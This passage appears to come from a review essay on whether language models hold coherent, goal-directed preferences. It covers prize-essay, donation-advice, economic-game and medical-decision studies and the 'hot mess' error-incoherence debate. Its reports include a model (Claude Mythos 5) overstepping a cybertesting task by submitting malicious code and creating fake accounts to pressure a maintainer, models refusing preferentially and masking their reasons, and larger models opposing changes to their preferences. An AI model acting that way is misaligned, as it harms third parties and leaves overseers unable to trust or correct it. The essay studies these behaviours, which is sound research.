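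This reply assumes that the plea makes a model try harder, but the plea may instead work as an instruction about what to produce. After the plea, essays were about 17 words longer and failure reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer entries. A model that preferred to win the prize but expected a plain, short essay to win would have no reason to change anything. Researchers could check this by telling the models what the judges reward and then varying the prize.

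A model might also not believe in the sponsor, which would make $q$ close to zero. Zhou and Ackerman point out that harmful prizes lowered the quality of the work, although the prompts presented them in the same way as other prizes. The models' output therefore depends on the sentence about the prize. This is not quite evidence of belief, since safety training could make a model write worse whenever a prompt mentions something like a bioweapon. When the models reasoned before writing their essays, the preferred outcomes still had no effect, and the models rarely expressed doubt about the offer in their written reasoning.

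If $q$ were small but above zero, larger differences in utility should have produced higher win rates. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable trend. Each extra unit of difference multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.14. The tenth of comparisons with the largest differences had the highest win rate of any tenth, 57.3%, but that lead came entirely from the policy outcomes, seemingly because models did worse work for policies they disliked.

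Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences of this kind do not motivate the models, and that seemingly misaligned ones are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion is the most likely explanation of their results, but those results cover only the quality of written work. A professional translator may care deeply about elephants and still translate no better for an elephant charity than for other clients. The study has no human comparison group, so we don't know whether people would have passed this test.

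### Advice, refusals and accuracy

A model's preferences do predict some of its other behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured the preferences of five unnamed leading models among 72 donation recipients. In separate conversations, each model advised a user which of two recipients to support, and how to divide \$100,000 among 36 of them. The advice closely followed the model's own preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 for the pairs and 0.80 to 0.91 for the division.

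Asking "which should I support?" is close to asking "which do you prefer?", and the prompt for the pairs described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own tastes. The refusals are stronger evidence that preferences guide behavior elsewhere. When the researchers let the models decline, all five refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three models also gave different reasons depending on the recipient's rank, calling the donation a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals about the lowest-ranked quarter of recipients and in 96% to 99% of refusals about the highest-ranked quarter. A user who saw a single refusal could not detect this pattern.

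Slama and colleagues then had the models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages, and told them that correct answers would earn money for one of the recipients. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be slightly less accurate for them, and two showed no clear relationship. One of the first two answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools, such as web research and computer security puzzles, preferences made no significant difference, though the researchers tried only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

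In both studies, preferences affected how well a model worked only slightly, if at all. They had much more influence on what it recommended and agreed to do. The finding that models keep choosing certain tasks even when they must carry them out is also about which tasks they choose, not how much effort they put in. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences once they start on a task, or that the preferences are associations learned from text, with no goal behind them. If the first explanation is right, the preferences could resurface where that training is weaker.

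### From questionnaires to games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated the same preferences in two ways. They gave three open-weight models 15 tests in the style of experimental economics, such as dividing money between oneself and another person. The models also played three games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule the prompt disclosed. For both, Abels and colleagues used the same utility function (shown here without its scaling factor):

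$$U = \theta_m[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y] - \theta_{eq}|X - Y| + \theta_{env}E.$$

Here $X$ is the model's own money, $Y$ is its partner's, and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The altruism weight $\theta_a$ is 0 if the model's choices give weight only to its own money and 0.5 if they weight both players' money equally.

In one of the games, players contribute tokens to a common fund. Suppose each token returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner. The contributor then loses 0.4 per token, so if nothing else matters, contributing is worthwhile when $0.8\,\theta_a > 0.4\,(1-\theta_a)$, or when the altruism weight $\theta_a$ is above a third. All three models had an altruism weight of about 0.5 in the economic tests, so they should contribute. But in all three games, their altruism weight was close to zero. They also gave the environment much less weight in the games than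 in the tests.

Poor planning can't explain this difference. When Abels and colleagues used the test results to predict only the last round of each game, where there is no future to plan for, the models still earned more for themselves than predicted. But utilities fitted in one game did help to predict choices in the others, so something carries over between games that the tests don't detect. Some of it may not be preference, because the researchers also carried over their estimates of each model's noise and habits, such as repeating its last move. A running score may also prompt a model to play to win, in which case the difference would be another change of role.

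The models' measured preferences still varied with context when they were instructed what to value. When they were told to care only about the environment, their average environmental weight was 0.99 in a game about preventing a collective loss but 0.42 in a game about sharing a resource. In the second game, restraint can protect both the resource and a player's own earnings, so some of the difference may arise because the two motives are hard to tell apart.

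### Recovering costs from medical decisions

Researchers can also infer a model's preferences from the decisions they care about, rather than measuring them in one setting and looking for them in another. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this with four kinds of medical diagnosis. In one conversation, a model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or deferred the decision.

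To see how decisions reveal penalties, suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. If the probability of illness is $p$, the expected penalties are $1-p$ for diagnosing it, $4p$ for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The policy with the lowest expected penalty is to rule out the illness when $p$ is below 12.5%, diagnose it when $p$ is above 50%, and defer in between. Someone who knows only the two switching points can calculate the ratios between the penalties. Real decisions are noisier, so Yamin and colleagues used a softmax rule to find the penalties that best explained them.

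They then counted how many decisions matched the lowest-cost option under those costs, and compared this with the number that matched under the costs each model said it would use.

| Model | Match with reported costs | Match with fitted costs | Match with fitted costs when the prompt included the model's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
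| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The models' reports about themselves predicted their decisions poorly. All of them overstated how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm. The fitted costs predicted decisions much better in most cases, but it is easy to read too much into the percentages in that column. Without a probability in the prompt, some models almost always deferred, and a cost function that assigns almost no cost to deferral will match those decisions regardless of the model's other preferences. A fairer comparison would include a rule that always predicts the model's most common decision.

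The last column also shows an inconsistency. When Yamin and colleagues added a model's own estimate to the prompt, the model deferred less and its implied costs changed substantially. An expected-utility agent's costs are separate from its beliefs, so reading its own estimate should not change how bad it considers a missed diagnosis. The model can still score highly because a cost function fits each set of decisions well, even though the functions differ.

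The fitted costs had some predictive value. Yamin and colleagues told the models to use particular costs and predicted how much their decisions would improve, judged by those costs, if they complied. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used costs fitted to the new decisions, but that figure partly measures how well the costs fit the decisions they came from. When the researchers instead supplied the true probability of illness, the same method failed, with a correlation of −0.26.

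### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

This method assumes that the stated probabilities are the ones that guide the decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in an earlier study of the same four models and medical conditions, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They mention a 2025 experiment by Pal and others on whether models bet in the same direction as their beliefs, and set out to derive exact conditions that hold whatever the model's preferences are.

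The first condition is that a stated probability must reflect everything the model knows that is relevant to its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of illness, but diagnoses 40 as ill and rules out illness in the other 60. If 18 of the 40 turn out to be ill (45%), but only 12 of the 60 (20%), the decisions reflect information that the stated 30% leaves out. The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the model must shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill.

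Yamin and colleagues prove that choices meet both conditions if and only if they could come from an agent that holds the stated probabilities as its beliefs and chooses its action probabilities $q_a$ to maximise

$$\sum_a q_a\,EU(a) - C(q),$$

where $C$ is a convex penalty that can make the agent choose partly at random. Softmax is one example. They let utility depend only on the action and the patient's true condition, because a utility function that could also depend on the evidence would fit any behaviour at all.

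All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the first test. Knowing a model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other models. Noise could explain part of this reduction. If a model rounds 33% to 30%, or its estimate varies between conversations, its decision may contain extra information even though the stated figure is sincere. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a weaker version, and only Llama on childhood fever failed.

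So the stated probabilities guide decisions, though imperfectly. The models that did best on these tests did not always have the most internally consistent probabilities. A belief can therefore influence what a model does even if the model's beliefs, taken together, would lead it to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

### Measuring whether a system pursues a goal

The softmax rule also suggests a way to measure goal-directedness without testing any axioms. A researcher proposes a goal, calculates how much each available action would advance it, and estimates how strongly the system favours the better actions. Abels and colleagues represent this strength by $\beta$, the inverse of a softmax temperature. $\beta$ is zero for a system that ignores the goal. The researcher credits the proposed goal for predicting actions better than chance does.

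Three precautions keep this from becoming trivial. The goal has to predict behaviour in new situations, which Shah's tailor-made utility function cannot do. It also has to predict behaviour better than a simple habit does, such as always deferring. And the researcher has to know what the system is capable of, because a system may fail to advance a goal through lack of skill. Zhou and Ackerman checked this by pleading with the models for effort, which showed that they had ability the sponsor's prize did not lead them to use.

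Measured this way, coherence and goal-directedness can each occur without the other. A utility function predicts the answers of the seven models that wrote for prizes 94.4% of the time, but those utilities had almost no effect on their work. Coherent answers therefore do not establish that a model has a goal outside the questions. The agent with cyclic preferences among fruits is incoherent, but the goal of getting fruit still predicts that it will take any of them over nothing.

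Conflicting answers and actions do not exclude a goal either. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reported, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Anyone who relied on those answers would have predicted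 restraint. The model also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, so the conflict may come from its beliefs as much as from its values.

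## Do more capable models deviate less, and are incoherent ones safer?

Claude Mythos 5 is a highly capable model, yet its answers conflicted with its actions, and this inconsistency did not stop it from attacking a real software project. The case fits poorly with two common beliefs: that inconsistency fades as AI systems improve, and that an inconsistent system is less dangerous. The optimisation argument supports the first belief only as a tendency, and no theorem implies the second. Either could still be true of most real systems, so we have to check them against measurements.

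### Fewer cycles in stronger models

Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had lower cycle rates. Wang and colleagues found the same trend in choices that the models had to carry out. They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which their 20 models scored from 12 to 57. For the Quora-style questions, the correlation between this index and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line fall and 0 would be no trend. Capability therefore accounts for a little under half of the variation between models.

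The trend does not depend on this particular index. Wang and colleagues tried six alternatives and got correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. But one of the six was the model's release date, which gave a correlation of −0.69. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides capability, including how developers train them to answer questions, and a correlation can't separate the effect of capability from the effects of these other differences.

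Position bias, which itself produces cycles, explains part of the trend, because several of the weakest models had very large biases. When Wang and colleagues excluded every model that favoured one position by about 3 to 1 or more, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60, and the correlation for professional tasks was only −0.25, which is not significant. However, five of the seven excluded models were among the eight least capable, and only 13 models remained. With so few, the data for professional tasks are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.70 to +0.35, so we can't tell from those tasks whether cycles decline with capability once position bias is removed.

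Reasoning may explain another part of the trend. The six least capable models in the study answered without reasoning, while the six most capable could reason first. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Mazeika and colleagues found the same trend in models that replied with a single letter.

### Why the ladder test disagrees

Ajayi and colleagues found no similar trend within one family of models. On their ladder test, the middle-sized GPT-5.4 Mini beat both the smaller Nano and the full-size GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. Two much smaller models that don't reason, Ministral 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored about the same as the full-size GPT-5.4 did with reasoning.

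One reason may be that the cycle counts come mostly from easy comparisons, while the ladders test small steps. Suppose a smaller model gets 10% of easy comparisons wrong and a larger one gets 1% wrong, but wording sways both equally when two options are close. Among widely spaced options, the cycle rate would be 9% for the smaller model and 1% for the larger one, but their ladder scores would be almost the same.

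The studies also cover different ranges of capability. Mazeika and colleagues compared many models, from small ones to the strongest of their time. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 are too few to establish a trend or rule one out, because a quirk in one model's training can change their order.

Size may be a poor guide to capability. Developers often make small models by *distillation*, training them on the outputs of a larger model, and the small model may inherit many of the larger one's preferences. Ajayi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that distillation could even make the smaller model more coherent than the larger one, which would explain why Mini outscored the largest GPT-5.4. But if OpenAI also distilled Nano, this doesn't explain why Nano scored lowest without reasoning.

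Reasoning helped at every size, and Nano with reasoning did better than both larger models without it. But flat curves also pass the test, and with reasoning on, the share of curves with a significant upward trend fell from 86% to 77% for Nano, from 82% to 70% for Mini, and from 77% to 66% for the largest model. So some curves may have stopped dipping because the model stopped responding to the steps.

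Taken together, the studies give fairly good evidence that stronger models make fewer gross reversals, and little evidence either way about fine distinctions.

Developers can also train models to be coherent. Yamin, Fernandes and Koch (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked models for the probabilities of various outcomes, then changed the payoffs and the wording while keeping the evidence the same. They trained the models to stick to their stated probabilities and choose the action with the highest expected utility. The models became substantially more coherent, and in many cases the improvement carried over to subjects and wordings that were not in the training data. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to show preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. Training can therefore make a model more coherent without making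 it more capable in general.

### The hot mess theory

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory that entities behave less coherently as they become more intelligent. If that is true of AI, a very intelligent system would be less likely to pursue a single harmful goal with great efficiency.

Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 entities, which included AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. None of the 15 knew the hypothesis. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this was also true within living creatures, AI models and organisations separately.

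The survey records the opinions of 11 judges, and its question about coherence combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post about a later study, pointed out that an entity can do poorly on one of these measures and well on the other. A company with a hundred unrelated projects is harder to describe by one goal than a worm that mostly feeds, but the projects need not interfere with each other. The ranking may partly reflect that intelligent entities can pursue more things.

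### Splitting error into bias and variance

The later study replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, put each question to the same model at least 30 times. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and *variance* is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. In the simplest version,

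$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

What they call *error-incoherence* is variance's share of the total, added up over all questions:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum \text{variance}}{\sum \text{error}}.$$

The share of error that comes from scatter is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average. Two hypothetical models illustrate this.

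| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Second model | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 75% |

The second model is more incoherent by this measure, although it makes only a tenth of the error. Its variance is also much lower, at 0.03 instead of 0.20. Variance makes up a larger share of its error only because its bias fell by an even greater proportion.

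When a model either passes or fails a test, the measure has a simple meaning. If the model passes with probability $q$, its squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and its variance is $q(1-q)$, so

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{(1-q)^2 + q(1-q)} = q.$$

On a single test, error-incoherence equals the model's success rate, so a model that passes nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 90%. Over many tests, it is the chance that a failure picked at random would have been a pass on another run.

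### What the measurements found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. These are all 2025 models that stronger ones have since replaced. The tasks included MMLU, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and 500 software problems from SWE-bench, which uses automated tests to check the model's code. The tasks also included questions about AI safety, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected. Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers to one of these safety questions on almost every attempt.

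On all these tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks don't automatically produce this result, because a model that fails the same test on every run has an error-incoherence of zero. This answers a LessWrong commenter who called the finding trivial because models make more mistakes on complex tasks.

Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, which holds difficulty constant. They split each model's attempts into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was much higher for the longer attempts. Groups with the same average accuracy can differ in how consistent their errors are. Suppose short attempts at a coding problem always pass one test and always fail another, while long attempts pass each test half the time. Both groups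 pass half the tests on average, but error-incoherence is 0% for the short attempts and 50% for the long ones.

When the researchers raised the amount of reasoning through the models' settings, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily cause the scatter. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model was uncertain from the start.

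Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. In a test with o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. Averaging ten answers from the first model in the table would cut its variance from 0.20 to 0.02 and its error-incoherence from 50% to 9%, but its squared bias would still be 0.20. Averaging is of little use to an agent whose actions can't be undone.

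The effect of size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 had no such rise on hard MMLU questions. Under the pass-or-fail formula, a small model that always fails a hard question has an error-incoherence of 0, and a larger one that gets it right half the time has an error-incoherence of 50%. Part of the rise may therefore be harmless, because it may come from larger models starting to answer hard questions correctly.

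In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained very small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They take this to mean that a network learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably. The LessWrong post objects that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing some other objective, so the result is weak evidence about misaligned goals.

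### Two meanings of "incoherent"

Error-incoherence doesn't measure how badly an agent violates the axioms. An agent that always chooses a parrot over a violin, a violin over a bicycle, and a bicycle over a parrot has cyclic preferences, but its answers never vary, so its error-incoherence would be zero whichever answers we treated as correct. The measure also doesn't apply to most preferences, because it requires a right answer, and there is no right answer to whether a parrot is better than a violin.

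An expected-utility agent can also behave variably. Another commenter on LessWrong noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player facing a skilled opponent plays each move a third of the time, so its moves would look highly variable if measured against a fixed target. This doesn't undermine the study's data, because its tasks have fixed answers, but it makes the results harder to extend to negotiation, conflict and other settings where being predictable is a weakness.

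The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* mainly argues that the paper measures error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, but draws conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense, the sort that would stop a system from pursuing a goal. A superintelligent system might make very few errors, nearly all of them due to variance. It would count as extremely incoherent by the paper's measure, but that would be no reason to trust its goals. The post also accuses the researchers of stressing the cases in which larger models did worse. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with model size in four of the five groups of MMLU questions.

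One of the paper's authors agreed with some of these criticisms, saying that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that parts of the text had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead, and the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls its relationship with intelligence inconsistent. But the paper's abstract still suggests that future AIs will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The new name makes it clearer what the researchers measured, but it doesn't add support for that prediction.

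David Johnston defended the step in the same discussion. He argued that an AI that was very good at achieving things but had the wrong objective would usually know the best way to pursue that objective and have no reason to act at random. Its failures should therefore be consistent, so highly variable failures are some evidence against a system of that kind. Johnston thinks the evidence is extremely weak.

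The direction of this argument seems right, but the evidence counts only if a system with a harmful goal would make different errors on the tasks in question. A system that wanted power would have no obvious reason to get chemistry questions wrong more consistently. On questions about safety, it might give the approved answer every time to avoid discovery.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a *dynamical system*, one whose state changes step by step according to a rule, and systems that optimise a fixed objective are extremely rare among all possible dynamical systems. The LessWrong post replies that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they are working hard to build ones that can carry out long plans.

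The measure also merges failures with different causes. An agent might delete a customer's files because it lost track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, because it never checked whether the files were in use, or because it cared too little about the customer. Repeating the instruction before the decision might prevent the first failure, and prompting the agent to check the files might prevent the second, but neither would help with the third. Any of the three could happen on every run or only on some.

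### What each kind of error implies for risk

The Mythos 5 incident shows that a high error-incoherence figure should give little reassurance. If we count the nine runs with unsanctioned actions as failures and the other 34 as passes, the model's error-incoherence is 34/43, or 79%. Yet in the worst run, the malicious code and the fake accounts served the same aim. The measure compares separate runs, so it can't show whether a model acts coherently within a run. A model that chose a different harmful goal each day and pursued it all day would also look incoherent by this measure.

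By this measure, any rare misbehaviour is mostly variance. Misbehaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has an error-incoherence of 99%. A pre-release test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of missing it, and if users then run the model 10,000 times, it should occur about 100 times. A model that misbehaves on every run is worse if nobody stops it, but the first test run would catch it.

Consistent errors can reveal a goal, although one repeated error is not enough. A model that always gives the same wrong answer about a chemical reaction probably has a false belief. But if its errors in bookkeeping, scheduling and coding all gave it more access to a company's servers, we would have reason to suspect it was seeking that access.

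Hägele and colleagues compare the failures of an incoherent AI to industrial accidents, and do not claim that such an AI is safe. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They also split bias into two gaps, one between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers intended. Greater capability may shrink both the first gap and the variance, so that most of the remaining errors come from training for the wrong objective. They therefore recommend more work on badly chosen objectives and on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing what its developers wanted.

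The risk depends on what a model prefers, so low inconsistency is not a danger sign by itself either. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models, which had fewer cycles, generally put a lower value on outcomes that give an AI power through force, which is reassuring, though some capable models were exceptions. Less reassuringly, larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own preferences, especially their strong ones. The researchers add that these stated preferences don't show that current models resist such changes. Nobody could have predicted either trend from the cycle rates.

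Inconsistency on one kind of task is also a poor guide to inconsistency on another. In Wang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V3 favoured the second of two questions by about 9 to 1, but had almost no position bias when it chose between professional tasks. The models Buchanan and Foster tested were nearly always transitive, but irrelevant options could sway their choices. None of these studies measured both cycles and error-incoherence, so it is unknown whether models with more of one tend to have more of the other. To find out whether an AI agent will misuse its access to a company's servers, a developer would learn more by testing it repeatedly on servers than by asking it to choose between items such as a parrot and a violin.
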